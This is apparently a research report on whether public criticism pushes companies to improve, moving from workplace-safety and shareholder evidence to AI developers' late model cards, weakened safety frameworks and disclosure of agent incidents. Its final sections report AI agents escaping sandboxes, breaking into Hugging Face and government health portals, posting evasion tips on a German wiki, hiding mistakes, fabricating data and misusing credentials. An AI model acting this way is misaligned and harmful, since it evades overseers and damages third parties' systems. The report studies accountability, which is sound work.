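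The policy also changed little besides publicity. Heese and Leonelli (2025) use the same cutoff in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* and point out that OSHA did not introduce rewards for whistleblowers or new protections against retaliation at the same time. Gender Shades offers no comparable way to isolate the effect of a single factor.

But most critics of a company want to know whether that company will improve, and Johnson's 73% and 210 inspections describe other employers who saw a competitor or neighbour in the news. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the named workplace improved too, but the figures don't measure that improvement. Publicising one company's failure may therefore do more good at other companies than at the one named.

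The Gender Shades comparison uses Amazon and Kairos to represent companies that nobody had criticised. If they had also improved their products after reading about IBM and Microsoft, the gap between named and unnamed companies would understate the effect of the publicity. Neither Amazon nor Kairos was measured in 2017, so the comparison could overstate or understate that effect.

Johnson found that publicity led to large improvements where unions were strong, including at workplaces without a union, and to none where unions were weak. He measured union strength by the share of each county's workers who were in unions and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which tends to weaken unions. Employers seem to have acted because workers could use the bad news to make demands. The effect was also larger where local newspapers were healthy.

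Business customers can exert the same kind of pressure. Starbucks dropped a flavourings maker a week after OSHA publicised the company's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A press release could also have worked by reminding managers that OSHA might inspect them next, but that doesn't easily explain the union results, since OSHA's inspectors enforced the same rules where unions were weak.

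### What private letters from shareholders achieve

No study of private criticism has a design as strong as the OSHA cutoff, but investors have kept unusually good records of their private criticism of companies. *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations* (Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach, 1998) uses the letters between TIAA-CREF, a pension fund for American university staff, and 45 companies that the fund contacted between 1992 and 1996 about how they were run. The fund asked some of them, for example, to let shareholders vote confidentially so that managers could not see who had opposed them.

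The fund reached an agreement with more than 95% of the companies, in over 70% of cases without a shareholder vote on its proposal. Carleton and colleagues independently checked what the companies had done and found that at least 87% had taken steps to comply. That is an impressive record for private letters, since the companies' actions were confirmed and not just announced.

A later study found a much lower success rate. Karakaş (2015), in *Active Ownership*, summarises research with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li on a large investor that pressed 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. They studied 2,152 sequences of contact, each about a particular issue, and found that the company made the requested change in 18% of them. These successes took two or three approaches and nearly a year and a half on average, although half came within a year.

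| Type of request | Sequences | Success rate | Average contacts per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate governance | 900 | 24% | 2.2 |
| Environmental and social | 1,252 | 13% | 3.7 |
| All | 2,152 | 18% | – |

TIAA-CREF succeeded with almost every company, while the investor in the later study succeeded with fewer than one request in five. Several differences may explain this gap. TIAA-CREF selected a small number of companies and asked for governance changes, some of which cost very little. It could also put a proposal to a vote of all the shareholders, which would have made the dispute public. The investor in the later study asked for a much wider range of changes, including environmental measures that cost money. Carleton and colleagues also report results by company, whereas Karakaş reports them by sequence.

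The 13% is probably the more useful starting point for someone asking an AI developer to improve safety, because it comes from more similar requests. But the investor making those requests had far more leverage than a researcher who writes to a bug-report address. A 2012 draft of *Active Ownership* explains that the investor wrote to, telephoned and met senior managers, and could also vote its shares or exclude a company from its portfolios. Neither success rate measures what the letters caused, because some companies would have made the change anyway and there was no comparison with similar companies that received no letter.

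This evidence doesn't fully separate private from public criticism either. In one case in the 2012 draft, the investor approached a well-known technology company about the environment after Greenpeace had publicly demanded that it become greener. After three approaches, the company adopted a plan to take back and recycle its products. Dimson and colleagues expected purely private approaches to be no less effective than those that followed a public event, but they did not test this. Their results give some reason to doubt it. Companies with a reputation to protect were more likely to agree, especially to environmental and social requests, and so were companies that faced several investors or other groups acting together. A private request may carry more weight when the company thinks it could become public.

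### How much of this applies to AI developers?

Johnson's finding that publicity changes the behaviour of onlookers should partly apply to AI, because the leading developers are few, compete directly and follow news about one another closely. But OSHA's press releases reported official findings that companies had broken written rules, and those companies had already paid or faced a fine. An outside critic of an AI company usually has neither a rule nor an inspector's report to cite, so the company can dispute the test itself, as Amazon did. Coverage of OSHA's fines was also new to many of the employers who read it, while an AI developer that appears in the news every day may barely notice one more critical article.

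Publicity also works only if someone can act on it. AI developers have no close equivalent of a strong local union, but they depend on scarce technical staff and on business customers who can switch to a competitor. Public criticism should therefore fix failures that worry those groups more easily than failures that harm people with no relationship to the company.

Gender Shades had two other advantages that criticism of safety failures often lacks. First, anyone could buy access to the products and measure the error again. Outsiders can also retest a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but buying access doesn't show them whether a developer ran a safety test it promised. Second, the fix made the products better for paying customers, as overall error fell at all three companies. But a filter that blocks weapons instructions may also block legitimate chemistry questions, and longer testing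 delays a launch, so companies have less reason to make those changes when a critic embarrasses them.

The shareholder studies apply most directly to publicly traded developers, and even there an investor's letter may not be enough. In *Fiduciary Oversight* (2018), a letter dated 15 June, a group of Amazon shareholders told Bezos that selling Rekognition to the police threatened privacy and the company's value. Amazon did not pause police use until June 2020, when it was facing nationwide protests.

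AI researchers could run a better test than any of these. Suppose outside testers find 200 minor flaws across several developers' models. They could report all 200 privately at the same time, give the developers a publication date for a randomly chosen half, and then compare how many flaws in each half had been fixed by that date. Economists who study how fast software vendors patch security holes have had to rely on differences in disclosure that arose for other reasons, which may also have affected how fast the vendors patched. Random assignment would remove that weakness, and developers would still be warned about every flaw.

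## Does public pressure make companies publish the safety information they promised?

In the two best-documented cases, Google and xAI eventually published their missing safety documents, but both were late, and Google was slowest to release the details its critics most wanted. A missing document should be the easiest failure for public criticism to fix, because anyone can see that a model card is absent, publishing one takes far less work than rebuilding a product, and outsiders can confirm the fix by reading the card.

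### What companies promised in Seoul

The main promises are in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, dated 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*), and others joined later. They agreed to publish a safety framework, to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to report publicly on how they were doing this, unless a disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to its benefit to society, and to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders helped to assess the risks. No authority enforces these commitments, and they set no deadline for reporting on a new model.

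Google had made a more specific promise to the White House in July 2023. It agreed to publish reports, including the safety evaluations it had carried out, on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and within days made it available to all of its free users. *Google breaks its promises*, an early criticism in the newsletter Transformer, pointed out that Google's announcement did not mention safety. Fortune magazine then began asking questions, and on 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told its reporters that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a different timetable, saying that the release was "experimental"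 and that Google would publish a card when it launched the production version.

Google had not published a model card by 9 April, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the promises that Google appeared to have broken. Google had also not told Nolan and Kahn whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, or its American counterpart had examined the model.

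Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was only a few pages long and said little about safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google told the reporters that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page version that gave the results of specific evaluations, which showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The new version mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

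The missing names became the focus of a campaign by PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. In PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the group accused Google of breaking the commitment to explain the role of governments and other outsiders, and called a protest for 30 June. Its British members also emailed their MPs. On 29 August it released an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, the letter asked Google to do three things:

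- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release
- publish safety evaluations for future models on a set timetable
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and give the dates of their tests

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, but also gave TIME the information it had withheld for five months. It named three testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and confirmed that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, though only after the release.

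Publicity probably led Google to release the first card sooner. Doshi had linked the card to the production launch, but it came out while Google was still calling the model a preview. The evidence is not conclusive, because Google had told Fortune a week before its article appeared that a card was on its way. Publicity more clearly explains why Google named the testers. Google had left them out of several documents and had not answered an earlier press question about government testing, but it named them when TIME was about to publish the parliamentarians' accusation.

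### Did Google keep naming its testers?

Google gave much more information about external testing in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which it published in November, the month it released the model. The report described what outsiders had tested and found on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, sabotage of AI research, and misalignment. Some of their findings were unflattering, such as that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions.

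But Google again called the testers only "third party evaluator(s)". It named only one outside laboratory, Panoplia Laboratories, which had run a biology trial using the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. A blog post the next month, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the organisations that had tested Google's models, including Gemini 3. Isaac and Larter also wrote that the institute had been testing Google's most capable models since 2023, but they gave no dates for Gemini 3. The post therefore doesn't show whether the institute had access before the release, which was the most important thing the parliamentarians had asked.

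Google's model cards for later models are shorter, and readers have to look up some information in an earlier card. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for Google's approach to evaluation.

Confidentiality does not seem to be a good reason for leaving out testers' names. OpenAI's entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the British and American government institutes and a Microsoft team as testers, along with the subjects each one covered. It also gives the longest continuous access any tester had, between two and three weeks.

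Google has partly fixed the problem. It published the missing safety results and now reports on external testing in more depth, but it has not adopted the full disclosure its critics asked for. A company that decides which releases its promise covers can also avoid a missed deadline by relabelling the product. Google used the word "experimental", and in April 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

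### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. It was also late with its safety framework, having published a draft in February and promised a revised version within three months. The following week, researchers at two competitors complained in public. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and objected that outsiders could not tell which dangerous capabilities it had tested for. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release without documentation "reckless". Both worked for companies that stood to gain from xAI's embarrassment, but anyone could check that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI only had to write up and publish the results.

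xAI's model card for Grok 4 and its new Risk Management Framework are both dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. They attracted little notice. On 29 August TIME was still reporting that xAI had not released a safety report for the model.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, argued soon afterwards that xAI's framework would reduce very little risk. To judge whether a model might escape human control, xAI relied on MASK, a test of whether a model lies when pressured, and would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the test cases. Stein-Perlman objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so a model could pass and still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman also found it implausible that xAI's security could, as the company claimed, keep a determined criminal group from stealing the model.

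*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks commitment by commitment, supports the view that xAI's new framework was not much of an advance. Zhu found that between the February and August versions, xAI weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 17 commitments, strengthened 10 and added seven. Critics got the finished framework they had asked for, but on balance xAI had loosened its existing commitments.

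An earlier xAI episode shows that a company can publish information quickly when doing so is easy. Someone changed Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its answers) without authorisation in February 2025, and again in May, when the chatbot began making racially charged statements. xAI responded by posting its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promising to keep them up to date. But as of June 2026, it had not updated them since December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), even though it had released newer models in the meantime.

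### Was it criticism or the law?

California's SB 53 turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The report they post with each new frontier model must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators took part. A company could meet that last requirement without naming the evaluators, so the law would not have settled the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law also protects employees who report dangers.

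If xAI published because of SB 53, its publications should cluster around the date the law took effect, and it should have released its model cards on time since then. Zhu's counts for the three main revisions of xAI's framework help test this.

| Revision of xAI's framework | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Legal position at the later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | SB 53 not yet signed, but new EU duties in force |
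| August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SB 53 about to take effect |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | SB 53 in force |

The August 2025 documents came out more than a month before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so the law cannot have required them. Criticism is a plausible cause, but so are the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which took effect at the start of August. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with those rules. The documents appeared about five weeks after Barak and Marks complained and less than three weeks after the EU rules took effect, so the dates fit either explanation.

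SB 53 is a much better explanation for the December version. xAI published it just before the law took effect and renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which closely matches the law's term, "frontier AI framework". This was also the only one of the three revisions in which xAI strengthened more commitments than it weakened. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

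The law has been less successful at getting companies to publish model cards on time. xAI released Grok 4.20 on 9 March 2026, according to *Grok 4.20* on changelogs-info, a site that tracks releases, but the model's card is dated 7 April. If the release date is right and xAI had not posted an earlier report, the card was 29 days late. In August the trade publication Forkast reported in *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) that the company had released a second model in a row without a card. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has published cards for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. If Forkast was right, both were late too.

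SB 53 also did not stop xAI from loosening its framework in June 2026, when the company weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments. The law allows such changes but requires a justification for material ones. Zhu found that xAI had published no account of any of its revisions, including this one. Because SB 53 does not define "material modification", xAI might argue that the duty did not apply, but this would be hard to argue when 44 commitments were changed or added.

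Public criticism may have led xAI to publish its first safety documents sooner, and the California law SB 53 probably prompted the December revision. But neither has made the company publish consistently on the day of a release.

### What do public scores achieve?

Two organisations have graded developers repeatedly, which puts more regular pressure on them than a single news story. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices. Its first four editions produced these overall grades:

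| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The three leading companies improved during the first year but not after that. The early gains may not be real, because the institute changed its indicators after the first edition. For the latest edition, it kept the indicators largely the same but added two, on serious incidents and military work, which may have lowered some grades. As with the Gender Shades retest, there is no comparison group, because nobody graded similar companies in private.

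Companies can provide information before the grades come out. For the 2026 edition, the institute emailed a 35-question survey on 20 April and gave its evidence to the reviewers on 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that few had been interested in taking part at first (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, but the replies are still a modest gain because they put new information on the public record.

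The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), provides stronger evidence. It measures disclosure, not safety, by awarding companies up to 100 points for publishing specific information. For instance, CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a point for naming the software it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can opt out.

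| Edition | Companies | Average score | How the researchers involved the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | They scored public documents, then let companies contest the scores before publication |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | They asked companies to submit reports and gave credit for newly released information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | They invited reports again, and compiled the information themselves for companies that did not submit one |

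The 2024 edition is one of the clearest cases of outside pressure producing disclosure. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which probably accounts for most of the 21-point rise in the average score. The researchers had approached the companies privately, but everyone knew that a ranking would follow and that a company could improve its position by releasing more. This is another example of notice before publication, and it also gave companies an immediate reward for disclosure, which most critics cannot offer. However, the 14 companies had agreed to take part and were probably more willing to disclose than those that declined.

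By December 2025 the average had fallen to 40, erasing most of that gain. It fell partly because the indicators were harder and the ranking included secretive newcomers such as xAI, which scored 14. But IBM scored 95 under the same rules, so other companies' low scores were largely a choice. The researchers suggest that the biggest developers settle for the middle of the ranking because coming last is embarrassing and they see little benefit in coming first.

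Safety frameworks have similar room for improvement. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling et al. (2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria. They calculated that a company could score 51%, almost three times the median, just by adopting the best practices its peers already use.

### Do the gains last?

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that leading companies were retreating from their safety commitments. Several news organisations reported the finding in July 2026, including WBUR in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The seven reviewers for this edition were Robert Trager, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Sneha Revanur, Yi Zeng, Stuart Russell and David Krueger.

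The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the change by saying the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". If that is the real reason, criticising one company at a time is unlikely to restore the promise, because each can point to the others.

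Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, complained that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. Such a penalty may partly explain Mistral's grade, but it does not affect the finding about pauses, which readers can check against the companies' published frameworks.

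Zhu's study independently supports the view that companies are retreating more broadly from their commitments. Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments across 12 revisions by seven of those developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as changes too, that share falls to just under half.

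Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. But when two other models recoded a sample, the share of weakened commitments fell only from 85% to 77% or 78%.

In the 2026 revision of its documents, Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones. Its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute rose from D to D+. But it was also one of the four companies that had backed away from an important promise to pause unilaterally.

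Critics may not notice a weakened promise, because companies often do not mention it. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published some account of what it had changed, such as a list or an announcement. Zhu found that for 64% of the changes, a reader could not tell from that account alone that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. In about half of the unclear cases, the account mentioned the general subject, and in the rest it gave no hint.

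Google DeepMind, for example, had set one danger threshold at the point where AI substantially speeds up research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It later removed both the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling access for governments and outside researchers. It later kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and left this change out of its list of 12 changes.

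Zhu found no sign that SB 53 had led companies to identify a larger share of the changes they made to their frameworks. Companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in five completed afterwards, though this is a small sample. The law requires a company to justify a new framework, but the company can do so by giving general reasons, without listing each promise it has changed. Zhu proposes that the law should require such a list.

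Anthropic already does something close to this for most revisions by publishing a "redline", a copy with every edit marked. Zhu checked one redline in full and found that it showed all five material changes, whereas Anthropic's written summaries had left out two. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, which also loosened its promise to pause.

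## Can outside investigators make a company reveal incidents it kept quiet?

Outside investigators can make a company reveal an incident, at least when it leaves public traces. On 4 September 2026, four researchers and Reuters exposed an incident that OpenAI had known about for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged it the next day and began publishing reports of other incidents on 16 September. Outsiders have to discover a hidden incident before they can criticize it, whereas critics of Google and xAI could see at once that a model card was missing.

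### The posts on a German wiki

That spring, OpenAI was giving AI agents timed exercises in looking up information on the web. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the agents could read the internet but were not supposed to post on it. On 24 May some of them posted on DSEwiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it as a message board to share answers, tips for getting round restrictions and ways to hide their behaviour.

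A moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them, and the agents made backup pages in response. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site on 21 June and that the editing stopped the next day. A few edits may have come later, because Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes six weeks of posting, which would run into early July.

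Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. With Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. But the researchers had only the posts as evidence, so naming OpenAI was an educated guess, according to Ars Technica. OpenAI later confirmed the agents were its own.

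Published totals for the posts differ. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on the German wiki, which is consistent with the roughly 17,000 the researchers counted there in their published report. The researchers counted about 18,000 across all the sites they examined, including PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. Ars Technica placed all 18,000 on the German wiki, but roughly 1,000 were elsewhere.

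### What did OpenAI know before the story came out?

The wiki's edit history showed what the agents had done, but the evidence that OpenAI had kept the incident quiet came from two people familiar with the matter. They told Seetharaman and Satter, for the Reuters story *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and had not disclosed it while executives dealt with the fallout from another one at Hugging Face.

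Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July, during internal tests of hacking ability, the company's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's research infrastructure. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face told it.

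Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at what its agents were doing, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that the company's statement did not say what it had known or when. If the visitors on 21 June were employees looking into the posts, someone at OpenAI knew about the posts 75 days before Reuters published.

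OpenAI did not receive the researchers' report before publication. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the news agency and the researchers had both declined its request to see the report, and that it could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not reviewed. But OpenAI had analysed some of the evidence the day before the story came out, and used that analysis to dispute an outside expert's view that some of the agents' conduct amounted to attempted hacking. The researchers therefore chose public criticism, with a last-minute chance for OpenAI to comment, over notice before publication. OpenAI could reasonably object that it could not check their claims, but it did not need their report to disclose an incident it already knew about.

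On 5 September OpenAI explained why it hadn't disclosed the wiki posts. It said it had treated misalignment largely as a research matter, which it covered in publications such as system cards, and that the posts looked like behaviour it had already described. It had handled the Hugging Face breach differently because it had damaged security at both companies. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI conceded it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents and promised a framework in the coming weeks.

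A general description of a risk is a poor substitute for a report of an actual incident. A website owner can read in a system card that a model sometimes evades oversight and still not know that agents have been posting on their site. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* criticised OpenAI for its habit of publishing categories of risk while withholding specific incidents.

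### How OpenAI's reporting framework works

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the reporting system the company had promised. OpenAI published it along with six reports. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment. The safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that an employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can take the case to senior leadership.

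The teams put each case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Cases it covers | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex ones, generally those involving third parties | No fixed limit |

OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, but it can delay the details for security or legal reasons, or to meet its obligations to disclose vulnerabilities responsibly. A published report should explain what happened, what harm it did and how OpenAI discovered it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

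The framework covers much more than security breaches. According to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), a case need not have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern, and it can arise at any stage from development to public use. OpenAI had said it kept quiet about the wiki partly because the posts were not a security incident, and that reason no longer applies under the framework.

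OpenAI left out the wiki incident partly because the behaviour resembled what it had already reported, and it could make the same decision again. It will give priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

The deadlines are also weakest where outsiders have the most at stake. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The incident that prompted the framework also involved someone else's property, a wiki, so it would probably have had no deadline under the framework.

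### What has OpenAI disclosed since?

The first six reports described models that hid mistakes, made up data, used a credential without permission or moved files to public websites. In three of the six, the misbehaviour took place mainly inside systems that only OpenAI could see. In one of those, OpenAI found 27 notes in which an unreleased model told itself to disregard its normal constraints. The investigation of a public wiki therefore led OpenAI to disclose incidents that the researchers could not have found by searching the internet.

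*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, 13 more than a month earlier. Most had happened in May or June. The four published that week all dated from June, and OpenAI had not learned about three of them until August or September. OpenAI rated two of the four "critical", including one in which a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

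Outsiders learned about these incidents by very different routes:

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From 24 May until late June or early July | Researchers and Reuters exposed it on 4 September |
| Hospital bed data | June | OpenAI reported it in October without naming the website |
| Unauthorised payment with someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | OpenAI found it in September and reported it in October |
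| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which disclosed it that month |
| False reports from an automated grader | 6 October | OpenAI reported it within ten days |

The last row is the best sign that the framework can work quickly. OpenAI was much slower with the older cases, partly because it had not noticed them, and a publishing deadline doesn't help a company notice incidents.

Other incidents became public because outsiders reported them. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository, only after third parties had made it public. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers calling themselves Swarmchasers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of those finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation,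 and the volunteers usually could not tell which company ran the agents. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki incident, although it said it was still notifying others its models had affected less significantly.

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The hospital bed case also dates from June and involved government health data. OpenAI did not name the website in its report of that case, so the two could be the same event, and counting them separately would require further evidence.

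### Did the exposure cause the disclosure?

Outside investigators almost certainly prompted OpenAI's acknowledgement on 5 September. The company had kept the incident from the public for weeks, and possibly for two and a half months, then confirmed it a day after the story appeared. Its spokesperson had told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. The outside review of the breach would not have revealed it either. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and earlier incidents from training were outside their scope, according to Redwood Research.

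After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Pressure from officials alone was evidently not enough, but OpenAI confirmed the incident within a day of a news report. The researchers had also found proof, and once the posts were public, OpenAI had much less to gain from staying silent.

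The causes of the framework are more mixed. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to the framework in response to the wiki incident, and the company published it 11 days later. This evidence is unusually direct because OpenAI announced the framework in the same statement that answered its critics. Raji and Buolamwini could only infer a link between their audit and most of the changes that followed.

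But 11 days is a short time to design a company-wide procedure and write up six cases, so OpenAI may have started some of the work earlier. It had been under scrutiny since July because of Hugging Face, and it said it was working with dozens of government agencies on these issues. It had also tended to save up several cases for one report or add them to a system card, so some of the six might have come out eventually anyway.

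European regulators may have known about the wiki before the public did. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had already told a regulator privately, and the story only informed everyone else. If it arrived later, the story may have prompted that report too.

Most likely, the Hugging Face breach made some kind of reporting system probable, and the wiki story made it come sooner and cover more kinds of incidents. OpenAI already had a procedure for disclosing security breaches like the Hugging Face one. The wiki case exposed a gap in that procedure, and the new framework covers exactly the kind of case it missed.

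### The limits of voluntary disclosure

Before the framework appeared, Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these. Johnston wanted legislators to expand those laws so that the public would learn of the next incident, whichever company caused it.

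The framework that followed supports much of this objection. OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and an employee who disagrees can appeal only to the company's leadership. The company described the first six reports as an initial set, not a full account of the cases it knew about. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases employees have flagged or how many the teams have rejected. The nineteen published reports could therefore cover nearly all the flagged cases or a small fraction of them, and a rise in published reports could mean worse behaviour or greater openness.

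A voluntary policy at OpenAI also doesn't apply to its competitors. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had all recently reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI said it hoped others would adopt similar standards, and that it was working on ways to report such incidents to the US government.

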